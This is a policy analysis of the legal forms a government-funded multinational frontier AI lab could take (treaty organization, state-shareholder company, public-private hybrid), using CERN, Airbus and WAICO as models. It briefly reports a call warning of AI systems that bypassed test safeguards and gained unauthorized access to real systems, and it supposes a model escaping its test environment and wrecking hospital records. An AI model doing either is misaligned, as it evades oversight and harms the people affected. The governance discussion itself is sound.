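# The Legal Form of a Multinational AI Lab: Treaty Organization, State-Owned Company or Public-Private Partnership

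## What a legal form decides, and the three forms on offer

A multinational AI lab is a research organization that several governments jointly set up and fund to build frontier AI, meaning models at or near the most capable in the world. The lab needs a legal form before it can hire researchers or buy chips, because an employer or buyer must be a legal person. Governments have three main options. They can found an organization by treaty, as European states did with the physics laboratory CERN. They can hold shares in a company, as France, Germany and Spain do in the aircraft maker Airbus. Or they can form a hybrid body with private firms as fellow members, as is common in EU research.

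When something goes wrong at the lab, its legal form determines whether an injured outsider can sue, who owes the money, and whether a parliament can do anything besides stop funding it. Founders can adjust much of this in the documents they sign, but each form comes with defaults, and some are hard to change.

### Why governments are discussing joint labs in 2026

The most obvious motive for a multinational lab is fear of losing access to foreign AI models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brookings analysis *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the US government lifted the controls. That same month, Klos and Dassen proposed a motion in the Dutch lower house,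 *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), arguing that the availability of a strategic technology should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. They asked their government to take the lead with European partners on computing power, research and talent.

Few countries can afford to develop frontier AI alone. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing sites, offers up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings therefore recommends that middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the European states, pool whatever needs scale, including major training runs and some research on foundation models, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. This offers only limited support for a joint frontier lab,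 because Brookings also argues in the same analysis that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. It would put most of the effort into robotics and industrial systems.

Joining a shared venture may also cause diplomatic problems. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Under the draft, a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If the restriction became policy, a seat in a treaty organization would be more visible than a minority stake in a company, though that is conjecture.

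Safety is a different motive, though people often conflate the two. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The signatories warned of AI systems that had bypassed test safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. They asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Such an institution would be an inspectorate, and the statement does not propose that governments build models themselves. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic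 statement of 10 November, also emphasizes shared responsibility, on the grounds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

An inspectorate has a strong claim to protection from the courts of the states it inspects, but a lab that makes a hazardous product has a weaker one, so support for an inspectorate is poor evidence of support for a lab. The coalitions differ too. By Stanciuc's account, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Yet France is one of the seven countries that launched a plan for a joint lab with the Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Italy, Luxembourg and Poland are also among the seven, and their leaders' names are not on the September list as Finland first published it. The plan has initial funding of over €1 billion, according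 to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### Why a slogan does not settle the form

Most public discussion of joint labs invokes a "CERN for AI" or an "Airbus for AI". CERN is an appealing model because states founded it in 1954, according to Chatham House, to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford. But governments can pool money under almost any legal form, and people who call for a "CERN for AI" want very different things.

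European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Its core is €107 million in research grants, and it creates no new physical institute, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, describes it as a "virtual institute" in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association told Science|Business that RAISE was still "a process rather than a structure". This matters legally because a series of grant calls cannot own a computer, employ anyone or appear in court.

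Other advocates mean an international safety institute that would test models built by companies. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses "CERN for AI" for a far more drastic plan to merge frontier AI efforts into one highly secure project. CFG, a European think tank, published a blueprint called *Building CERN for AI*, which describes a lab that would build general-purpose models itself. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, roughly three hundred times the grants for RAISE, which has the same label. CFG also commissioned a legal comparison of six existing organizations, including CERN. The comparison favoured an EU body called a Joint Undertaking, and CFG rejected CERN's own form, the treaty organization, because it takes too long to set up. A lab could therefore carry CERN's name but have a quite different legal status.

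"Airbus for AI" is no more precise. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose a "Public AI Company" in which each country would take part through a national entity, which could be a private firm such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory. They do not settle on a structure. It could be an Airbus-style merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation whose members keep substantial autonomy or, most likely in their view, a custom design. These options differ greatly in law. After a full merger, one company owns the assets and the former owners hold its shares. A cooperative is owned by the members who use its service. In a federation, each lab can remain a separate entity, so someone with a claim against one lab may have no claim against the others.

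Earlier European projects give reason not to expect too much of legal form. *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (Nouveau, 2026) compares Airbus with other European projects, including Gaia-X in cloud computing and Galileo in satellite navigation. Four factors stood out, none of them legal form: how attractive the partners' alternatives are, whether the partners bring different capabilities, how far governments can shape demand, and whether everyone expects a fair return. A well-drafted statute will not make a lab succeed if its members would rather buy from an American supplier, but it still decides what happens to an outsider whom the lab harms.

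A body's function does not determine its legal form. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies by function into seven models. One of these is joint research, which would include a multinational lab whatever its legal form.

### The legal terms

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. A firm that sells magnets to CERN contracts with CERN itself and bills CERN instead of dividing the bill among the member states.

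A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Six countries founded the European Economic Community by signing one in Rome in 1957. The country where an organization created by treaty has its seat or main facilities is its host state, as Austria is for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The organization and its host state normally sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets out the organization's legal position in that country. Under the 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States, for example, American police may not enter the UN's premises in New York on official business without the Secretary-General's consent.

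That rule about the police is one of the exemptions that lawyers call privileges and immunities. States exempt an organization from their courts, searches, taxes and some of their laws so that it can work independently. Outsiders notice immunity from the courts most. A New York court will not ordinarily hear a claim against the United Nations, however strong the claim, unless the UN waives its immunity and allows the case to go ahead.

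Companies instead rely on shares and limited liability. A share is a unit of ownership that usually carries votes and a claim on profits. If three governments hold 40, 40 and 20 of a lab's hundred shares, any two can outvote the third when a decision needs an ordinary majority, so the smallest owner has more weight than its stake suggests. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a government invests €200 million in a lab that collapses owing €1 billion, it loses the €200 million, but the creditors cannot claim more from it.

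### The three forms

A treaty organization, also called an intergovernmental organization, is a body that states create by treaty, with its own organs and legal personality. Member governments typically send delegates to a council, which approves the budget and appoints a director. The staff answer to the organization rather than to their home countries. A headquarters agreement with the host state settles how much of that state's law applies on the organization's premises and who may enforce it. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organizations, such as the World Health Organization, from informal groupings, such as the G7. An informal grouping is hardly practical for a lab, since a legal entity has to own the computers.

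A state-shareholder company is a company under one country's law in which one or more governments hold shares, directly or through state-owned firms. The founders register it and adopt statutes, the company's internal constitution. They usually also sign a shareholder agreement, a contract among the owners that sets board seats, vetoes and limits on selling shares. The company pays taxes, deals with regulators and can go bankrupt like any other. The home country's government has an advantage because its legislature can change the company law on which everyone else relies. Some business forms also make the owners liable for the business's debts. Airbus, for example, began as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French form of joint venture with this rule.

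A public-private hybrid is an entity in which public bodies and private firms are both members or funders, under a founding act that divides control between them. The EU's standard version is the Joint Undertaking, a body under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that runs research with public and private partners. CFG notes that some Joint Undertakings have entirely public boards, while others give seats to private or international participants. The category is looser than the other two because "public-private" describes who takes part more than the legal form they use. That form might be an EU body, a company or a foundation, and the legal consequences differ for each. A venture can also change its form over time. The satellite operator Intelsat went through three legal forms between 1964 and 2001.

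### Four questions to ask of each form

Suppose six governments run a lab together. A model escapes its test environment and wrecks the patient records of a hospital group in one of the six countries.

The legal form determines which body initially holds decision rights, which are the powers to approve budgets, appoint leaders, start or stop work and release results. A company board that can meet at a few hours' notice can use these powers faster than a council of diplomats that meets twice a year.

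The legal form determines which courts and regulators have power over the lab. The hospital's lawyers need a judge who will hear their case, and a data-protection authority needs the right to inspect the lab's servers. Both can usually proceed against a company, but a treaty organization's immunity may block them before anyone has looked at the facts. But the founders want immunity because it stops the host state from using its own courts and police to pressure a lab that also belongs to five other countries.

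The lab's legal form affects who pays for damage. If a hospital wins a claim against the lab but the lab has spent its money on chips, the hospital would want to recover the money from the governments behind the lab. Limited liability makes this harder if the lab is a company. Whether governments are liable for a treaty organization's debts is less settled, and the founding treaty may not address it.

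A national parliament votes its country's funding for the lab and may get to ratify a founding treaty. After the accident, its members will also want to see the test logs and an auditor's report, and to question the director in committee. The legal form determines whether they can demand these from the lab itself or can only question their own minister about it.

The table gives the usual textbook answers, as a starting point to test against the evidence. Founders often write different terms into their documents.

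| Question | Treaty organization | State-shareholder company | Public-private hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A council of member states | A board and the shareholders, under company law and the shareholder agreement | A governing board, with votes divided by the founding act |
| Which courts and regulators have power? | National ones only as far as immunity or a waiver allows | Those of the home country and of the countries where it operates | Depends on the legal shell; for a Joint Undertaking, largely EU institutions and courts |
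| Who pays for damage? | The organization; whether its members must also pay is open to dispute | The company; shareholders lose only their investment | The entity; members' exposure usually ends at their agreed contributions |
| What do national legislatures control? | Ratification of the treaty and the national contribution | Money to buy shares, and oversight of the minister who holds them | The national contribution, and any national law the entity needs |

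## Treaty organizations: what founding treaties say about who decides

People who want a treaty organization for AI usually have CERN in mind. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), has only twenty articles and a financial protocol. It came into force in September 1954, and the members revised it in 1971. It gives governments, acting together, nearly all the decision rights, down to the number of staff posts. It allows considerable flexibility in running research programmes but almost none in changing the organization's purpose.

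### The Council and its votes

Article IV creates a Council and, for each laboratory, a Director-General assisted by a staff. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote, however much it pays. The Council decides scientific, technical and administrative policy, approves research programmes, adopts the budget, sets the number of staff posts and publishes audited accounts. It must meet at least once a year.

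Chatham House describes CERN's Council as working by simple majority, which is the default rule, but most of the decisions that governments care about need more than a simple majority. The table gives the thresholds in CERN's Convention and applies them to a hypothetical organization with 24 members. A quorum is then thirteen delegations, and the lower figures assume that only thirteen attend and all of them vote.

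| Decision | Required majority | Fewest votes, with 24 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy questions | Simple majority of states voting | 7 |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of states voting | 9 |
| Approving or redefining a new programme; appointing or dismissing a Director-General; setting the contribution scale; expelling a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all members | 16 |
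| Admitting a new state | Unanimity of all members | 24 |
| Amending the Convention | Written acceptance by every member | 24 |

When a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against it, so nine absent governments could block a new machine.

Members need not join every programme, and those outside a programme generally have no vote on its day-to-day business. If a decision that needs a two-thirds majority directly concerns a programme, that majority must include two-thirds of the states taking part in it. A state loses its vote if its arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control.

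The Director-General is the chief executive and legal representative, and attends Council meetings without a vote. The Council can delegate further powers to the Director-General by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The Council also formally appoints and dismisses staff on the Director-General's recommendation, though it can delegate this power too.

These rules suggest that a treaty lab could react to an emergency faster than its reputation implies. A director with the powers of CERN's Director-General could probably halt a dangerous training run without consulting 24 governments, because the chief executive is responsible for running the laboratory. Changing the programme's definition afterwards would require approval from 16 of those governments.

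### How members share the cost

Under Article VII of CERN's Convention, every member state contributes to capital spending and running costs. Every three years the Council sets the scale of contributions, based on each country's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council can cap any one state's share of a programme's cost and adjust a state's contribution for special circumstances, such as low income per head.

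Suppose three countries with national incomes of €3,000 billion, €1,500 billion and €500 billion share a programme costing €100 million a year. They pay €60 million, €30 million and €10 million. Each has one vote, so the two smaller payers can form a two-thirds majority against the country that pays most of the cost. The largest payer can protect itself by staying out of a new programme, since a member has to take part in only one of the programmes in CERN's basic programme. It can also press for a cap on its share before work starts.

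A state that joins late makes a special contribution towards past capital spending, and the money reduces the other members' bills. An AI lab would benefit from a similar rule, because otherwise a government could wait until the lab had built a good model and then join by paying only a share of the running costs.

Unlike shareholders with limited liability, CERN's members must cover any deficit if the organization dissolves. Article XIV divides the deficit among the existing members in proportion to their current contributions, but it does not expressly give an injured outsider a claim against them.

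### A new machine, from proposal to funding

The procedure for a large new machine shows how these powers fit together. On paper, under CERN's Convention and its financial protocol, it runs as follows:

1. The Director-General's staff prepare a design and a cost estimate. The Council has a Scientific Policy Committee and a Finance Committee to help it judge such proposals.
2. The Council approves the programme by two-thirds of all members. In the same decision it defines the programme, including the administrative and financial terms.
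3. Each state notifies the Council's president in writing whether it will take part. The Council can fix a minimum period of participation, together with a spending limit for that period. It can later change either one only if no participating state votes against the change.
4. The participating states divide the cost according to the income scale and any cap.
5. By 1 September each year the Director-General submits estimates for the following year. The Finance Committee, on which every member sits, examines them, and the Council adopts the budget by two-thirds of the states voting.
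6. If costs rise, the Council has to approve an estimate of the extra spending. If the design changes enough to alter the programme's definition, the proposal goes back to a vote of two-thirds of all members.

A Council that approves a ten-year project still votes on a budget each year, so approval does not release all the money at once. This arrangement suits an accelerator because its design stays fairly stable once construction begins. It would be more awkward for an AI lab that had to revise its computing budget with every generation of models. The founders could reduce the problem by defining the programme broadly and setting a generous spending limit.

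The Convention originally provided for one laboratory, so when physicists in the 1960s wanted a second, with an accelerator of about 300 gigaelectronvolts, the members had to amend the treaty first. The Council recommended amendments in December 1967, and they took effect in January 1971, after every member had accepted them in writing. The Council approved the accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, the next month, and it started up in 1976. The financial protocol was much easier to change, because two-thirds of all members can amend it. Changes that the Council adopted on 22 December 1970 took effect 26 days later.

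Founders who expect a lab's work to change quickly should therefore put as much as possible in annexes that the council can amend, rather than in the treaty.

### Features of the form and choices by CERN's founders

International law governs the relations between members of any treaty organization, so no single country's legislature can rewrite the rules. At CERN, if the Council cannot settle a dispute between members over the Convention, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless the states agree on another method. Delegates on a treaty organization's council follow instructions from their governments.

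Article III of CERN's convention opens membership to states only, so private firms cannot be members. A chip maker can sell to CERN, and the Council can agree, by a two-thirds vote of all members, to cooperate with outside institutions, but neither arrangement gives a company a vote. A treaty can be written to give companies a larger role. Intelsat's 1973 treaty, for example, let governments designate telecommunications companies to invest and take part.

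The members' consent is also essential, since a treaty binds only states that accept it. But states can consent in advance to being outvoted, so CERN's requirement that every member accept each amendment was a choice. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind all members once two-thirds have ratified them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Giving each state one vote was also a choice. The International Monetary Fund instead weights votes largely by financial stake.

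The purpose clause in CERN's convention would be the most awkward provision for an AI lab to adopt. Article II bars CERN from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. That is sensible for particle physics, but a frontier lab with the same clause might have to publish a model that could help people build biological weapons. Lawyers might argue that a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are not "results", but they could easily lose. Amending the clause would then take the agreement of every member, including any that wanted the weights published. Founders would do better to let the council decide what to release, under a voting rule chosen for that purpose.

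Another clause in CERN's founding treaty could weaken an AI lab that adopted it. Members promise to facilitate the exchange of scientific information, but a state need not share information if it considers disclosure contrary to its security interests. Governments rarely need this exception in particle physics, but they might use it constantly in frontier AI.

### CERN's privileges and immunities

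The Convention itself grants very little immunity. Article IX gives CERN legal personality in every member state and leaves the rest to separate agreements, which are to grant the privileges and immunities, "if any", that the parties agree are necessary for CERN's work. A treaty organization could therefore, in principle, have no immunity.

In practice CERN has extensive privileges. It signed a headquarters agreement with Switzerland in 1955. When its site expanded across the border, it signed an agreement with France in 1965, which the two sides revised in 1972. A protocol of 2004 sets out a common list for the member states that join it:

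- **Premises and archives.** National authorities may not enter CERN's buildings without its consent, and its documents are inviolable wherever they are.
- **Courts.** CERN is immune from legal process in its official activities. The exceptions are waiver by the Council, claims over road accidents involving its vehicles, enforcement of certain arbitration awards, and counterclaims directly connected to a case that CERN has brought itself.
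- **Taxes and customs.** CERN pays no direct taxes on its official activities and has relief from duties on goods for official use.
- **People.** State delegates and staff have immunity for acts in their official roles, and the Director-General has wider, diplomatic protection.

The protocol also requires CERN to provide ways to settle disputes over its contracts and over damage it causes, so outsiders should have some route to a remedy even if they have no access to a court. Critics of CERN's collider have nevertheless gone to court. An organization with immunity may still have to follow local safety law. The fusion project ITER, another treaty organization, must obey French nuclear safety rules.

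For an AI lab, the protection of archives may matter as much as immunity from lawsuits. It would probably prevent the host state from obtaining model weights, and a regulator from obtaining training logs and internal safety reports.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest treaty organization for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan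 University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records five more signatures on 31 July, by Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

The agreement is probably not yet in force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and put the number of founding members at 38. It described the organization as still in preparation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had then accepted the agreement. Two acceptances would be a very low threshold for a multilateral treaty. CERN's Convention needed seven, including one from Switzerland as the future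 host, and those seven states had to account for at least 75% of the contributions.

It is less clear who would hold the decision rights. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) says the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, functions, organs, decision procedures and membership, but the report does not name the organs or give the voting rules. It describes the members as committed to sovereign equality and to building the organization through consultation, which would fit one vote per state or decisions by consensus but proves neither. China proposed the organization and will host it. Russia's foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, which suggests that China also keeps the treaty's official records. None of these roles gives China extra votes, but a host has everyday influence over visas, buildings and power supply. The immunities in WAICO's eventual headquarters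 agreement will help determine how far that influence extends.

WAICO is a cooperation body, not a lab. Its priority is to help developing countries use AI through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research, according to CCTV News. It is also meant to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source software among its main functions. Joint research could in principle grow into something larger, but these accounts describe no commitment by members to pay for a computing centre or train a model together.

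The agreement also appears to demand little of its members. CCTV News reports that joining will not restrict a country's cooperation with others or put unnecessary limits on its AI development. This may help explain why the agreement was signed less than a year after it was proposed. A treaty that committed the same countries to billions of euros and shared control of a frontier model would presumably take longer.

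Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes a more ambitious design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). States would first agree on a framework convention, then add protocols as consensus allowed. Separate protocols, each with its own voting rules, would create a consortium for computing resources and a facility for evaluating frontier models, both accountable to the governing council. As far as the official descriptions show, the signatories have not adopted this plan. Its advantage for building a lab is that states willing to pay for a computing centre could go ahead without asking every member to join. CERN's optional programmes allow much the same within a single treaty.

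### Does treaty status protect independence and funding?

Chatham House argues that CERN's intergovernmental status, immunities and direct government funding give it more insulation from political pressure than even a national laboratory can have. Hoos and Irgens argue that the treaty gives CERN political legitimacy, independence from industry and from any single nation, and stable funding that can last for decades. They sit on the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI research laboratories that campaigns for a CERN for AI.

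CERN's Convention gives good support to the claim that a treaty organization can be independent of any single government. Article VI bars the Director-General and staff from seeking or accepting instructions from a government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The largest contributor cannot veto the budget, and the host states cannot search the premises at will. A company registered in Paris or Berlin would find it much harder to resist its home government.

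CERN is not independent of its member governments as a group. They appoint the Director-General, can dismiss that person, and vote on the budget every year. In March 2022 the Council suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House cites the suspension as evidence that the structure protects CERN against the actions of individual states. But it was also a political decision that member governments made through the Council, so "depoliticized" is the wrong word for this collective control. It may well be desirable for a frontier AI lab, since few governments would fund a powerful model that they could not jointly control.

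CERN's treaty does not require two of the features that Cairne admires. Hoos and Irgens praise CERN's member countries for each sending one scientific and one political delegate. The Convention allows each country up to two delegates but does not specify who they should be, so a government could send two diplomats. Hoos and Irgens also attribute CERN's independence to its purely public funding, but Article VII allows a Director-General with the necessary delegated authority to accept gifts if the conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. A new lab that wanted to keep out private donors would need a stricter clause than CERN's.

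CERN's Convention protects funding less than the claim about stable funding suggests. It binds each member to contribute, and a finance minister cannot reduce one country's share without persuading the Council or breaking an obligation. But it fixes no overall level of spending, and more than a third of the states voting can reject a budget. A member can also leave. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so the notice period is between one and two years. Founding members could not leave during the first seven years. A state that stops paying keeps its vote until its arrears exceed two years' contributions.

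The minimum period of participation is a firmer commitment. Under the Convention, if the Council sets one for a programme, members that have joined cannot leave the programme or CERN itself until the period ends. An AI lab could use a similar rule to secure, for example, five years of funding for a computing site. But the founders would have to negotiate it, and a shareholder agreement could contain a similar promise. CERN's success and the cost of abandoning half-built machines probably explain its seventy years of funding at least as much as its legal form does.

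The objection about delay has better evidence behind it than the funding claim. Amending CERN's Convention for a second laboratory took more than three years, a period that spans several generations of AI models. Huang supports a treaty-based AI organization, but concedes in Völkerrechtsblog that members' differing interests often produce deadlock at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chatham House warns that a CERN for AI could be too expensive or cumbersome, but notes that a lab could grow much faster than an accelerator because it can add computer chips in stages. Delays are worst when states write or rewrite the treaty, and a director with wide delegated powers can avoid them once the lab is running.

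Rigid staffing is also a risk, but the treaty causes only part of it. CERN's Council decides how many posts there are, and a lab competing for AI researchers could lose candidates while it waited for a vote. However, the Convention sets no salary scale, and the Council can delegate hiring. Chatham House thinks a CERN for AI would need incentives that compete with private industry's. A treaty could let the director offer them. It would be harder to persuade two-thirds of the member governments to approve a budget that pays a few AI researchers many times a minister's salary.

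## Companies owned by states: what statutes and shareholder agreements say

A company's board can offer an AI researcher a high salary without the approval of two-thirds of the member governments. But governments that own a company lose the direct control that CERN's members have through their Council. They have to rely on company law, contracts with the other owners or a treaty governing the company. Airbus, the uranium-enrichment company Urenco and the research company European XFEL have combined these tools in very different ways.

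### How owners control a company

Shareholders vote at the general meeting, which appoints directors, approves the accounts and can amend the statutes, though amendments usually need a larger majority than ordinary business. The board normally runs the company. In some countries, including Germany and Austria, a public company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers.

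Directors owe their duties to the company, even if a particular shareholder nominated them. The articles of Vienna Airport (2024), whose shareholders include the city of Vienna and the province of Lower Austria, contain a typical clause requiring the management board to run the company in the company's best interests, taking the shareholders' interests into account. A director whom Spain had nominated to an AI lab's board would therefore have a weak legal case for voting for a worse site because it was in Spain. The rule varies by type of company. In a German private limited company, or GmbH, the shareholders can give the managers binding instructions, which shareholders of a German public company generally cannot do.

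Governments that want more control than their votes provide can negotiate a list of reserved matters, decisions that the board cannot take without the consent of certain owners or a very large majority. For example, a lab's board might be free to set salaries and research priorities but need the consent of every founding state to sell model weights. Founders can put the list in the statutes or in a shareholder agreement. An agreement is easier to keep confidential, but it binds only those who sign it, so founders have to make each new investor sign.

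A golden share is a special share that gives a government a veto over certain decisions, such as a takeover, however little of the company it owns. EU law limits golden shares because they can deter investors from other countries. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because no precise, objective criteria limited the minister's powers. On the same day it accepted Belgium's powers over two gas companies because they covered specific strategic decisions, the minister had to act within strict deadlines, and the companies could appeal to a court. A government that wants a golden share in a European AI lab should therefore specify the decisions it can veto and its security grounds for doing so.

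### Airbus: governments were lenders before they were shareholders

Airbus began with a loan agreement between governments, followed by a partnership of manufacturers that had no share capital. Germany acquired its first direct stake only after a deal in December 2012.

On 29 May 1969, after Britain had pulled out of the project, France and Germany signed a loan agreement to develop the A300B airliner. The Dutch treaty journal, Tractatenblad, reprints it in *Overeenkomst inzake de verwezenlijking van de Airbus A-300 B* (1971). Each government promised half of 2,050 million francs in repayable advances. The manufacturers would repay 0.06% of the total for each of the first 130 aircraft they delivered, and the rate would rise in steps to 0.35% from the 151st. After 150 deliveries the governments would have recovered only about 11% of their money this way, plus a percentage of spare-part sales,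 so they were taking a large commercial risk without owning any of the business.

A committee of the two governments supervised the programme. The governments had to approve the choice of engine, and the manufacturers needed their consent to give work to firms from other countries. According to IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by Georges Ville, contracts for series production also needed approval. Ville negotiated the agreement for France and later became Airbus Industrie's finance director. By his account, the governments deliberately let the manufacturers decide the design, the suppliers and the industrial organization. But they told the manufacturers to divide production roughly in proportion to each country's advances.

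The Netherlands joined in December 1970, providing 6.6% of the advances. Under the accession agreement in Tractatenblad, the Dutch representative could veto amendments to the agreements, changes to the Dutch share, changes to the terms for repaying the Dutch government, and approval of the main contract with the manufacturers. On everything else the Netherlands could only give advice, and it could not stop France and Germany from cancelling the project. An AI lab with one or two large funders could offer its smaller members similar terms.

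#### The GIE of 1970

Airbus Industrie was founded on 18 December 1970 as a GIE, the French form of joint venture. Its members were the manufacturers Aérospatiale, owned by the French state, and Deutsche Airbus, the German industry's joint company. CASA of Spain joined in 1972. According to IRSEM, Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus each held 47.9% of the members' rights, and CASA held 4.2%. Airbus (2009), an anniversary statement by the company, also lists Britain's Hawker Siddeley and the German-Dutch group VFW-Fokker as partners in the GIE, but Ville's table gives neither of them any rights as a member, and Hawker Siddeley took part under a contract.

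CASA's 4.2% share was based on an aircraft order. Spain promised that its airline Iberia would buy 30 of the planned 360 aircraft, or about 8.3%, and CASA received half that percentage as its share. Iberia cancelled its order a few years later, but CASA kept its share. An AI lab could similarly tie a country's share to a promise to buy computing time or model access. It should decide in advance what happens to the share if the country breaks the promise.

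A GIE has full legal personality but needs no capital, which suited partners with little cash. Its members can write most of their own rules, but French law requires unanimity if they set no voting rule. According to IRSEM, the members' liability for the GIE's debts delayed the launch because the French state backed Aérospatiale, while Deutsche Airbus could offer only its capital of 50 million marks.

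No government had a vote in the GIE. France could put pressure on Aérospatiale as its owner, while Germany depended mostly on its loans and the 1969 agreement. Either government could refuse to fund the next aircraft, which was a powerful veto but available only every few years. Leaving was also difficult, since the governments had agreed no procedure for withdrawal and Ville describes winding up a GIE as practically impossible. He thinks this helped Airbus survive the crisis of the mid-1970s, when many people were calling for its closure. That is plausible, though he was a senior insider defending a structure he had helped set up, and the governments' money must have mattered too.

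British manufacturers returned as full partners in 1979. The two largest members then held 37.9% each, according to *History of Airbus*, while British Aerospace held 20% and CASA held 4.2%.

#### A company with shares, from 2000

In July 2000 Aérospatiale-Matra, DaimlerChrysler Aerospace and CASA merged to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). Airbus became an integrated company in 2001, according to Université populaire de Toulouse's *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*. The founders registered EADS in the Netherlands, so none of the three states with an interest in it could change the company law that governed it.

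France owned some EADS shares directly, about 15% at the end of 2011, whereas Germany relied on the carmaker Daimler to represent it, according to CBS News' *German government to take stake in plane maker EADS*. A shareholder pact, the Participation Agreement, bound the main owners. France and Germany could veto management decisions, according to FlightGlobal. Germany's influence therefore depended partly on a private company, which became a problem when Daimler wanted to sell its shares.

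On 5 December 2012 the owners agreed to replace the pact, and shareholders voted on the new rules on 27 March 2013. The main terms appear in EADS (2012), the company's announcement:

- France and Germany would each hold about 12% and Spain about 4%, with a right to buy one another's shares before outsiders could.
- No shareholder, and no group of directors, would have a veto.
- No shareholder or group could cross a threshold of 15% of the shares and votes, presumably with an exception for the three states' own alliance.
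- At least eight of the twelve board members would be independent, and most would be EU citizens.
- If any of the three states asked, all three would vote against changes to certain governance rules.

Germany's state bank KfW and other public bodies would hold 10.2% after buying shares from Daimler and private investors. EADS then planned to buy back and cancel up to 15% of all its shares, which would bring Germany to its 12% without further purchases. France had about three percentage points too many and placed them, without votes, in a Dutch foundation, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012). EADS (2013) announced two days before the vote that Spain had permission to sell up to 1.15% of the company early to come close to its 4% target.

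The governments kept a few security powers. EADS put sensitive military assets into separate "national defence companies". France and Germany each must consent to three outside directors of their own defence company, and two of those directors also sit on the main board. Under a separate contract, EADS agreed to consult France before voting its shares in the fighter-jet maker Dassault Aviation. An AI lab could use a similar subsidiary for classified work, so that one government's secrecy rules would not apply to the whole lab.

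Today the governments hold slightly less than they planned. France holds its shares through SOGEPA, Germany through GZBV and Spain through SEPI, according to Airbus' *General information*. Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG* puts their stakes at 10.83%, 10.82% and 4.08% in June 2026. Together they hold about 25.7%, enough to defeat any proposal that needs three-quarters of the votes but not one that needs a simple majority. No government can block a new aircraft or a factory closure through its shares alone, but governments can still use their public powers, such as export licensing.

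Someone who proposes an "Airbus for AI" should therefore specify which Airbus they mean. Governments lent money to the early Airbus and in return had a say in a few big decisions. They now hold a quarter of the shares in a successful company but have very little control over what it builds.

### Urenco: a commercial company under a committee of governments

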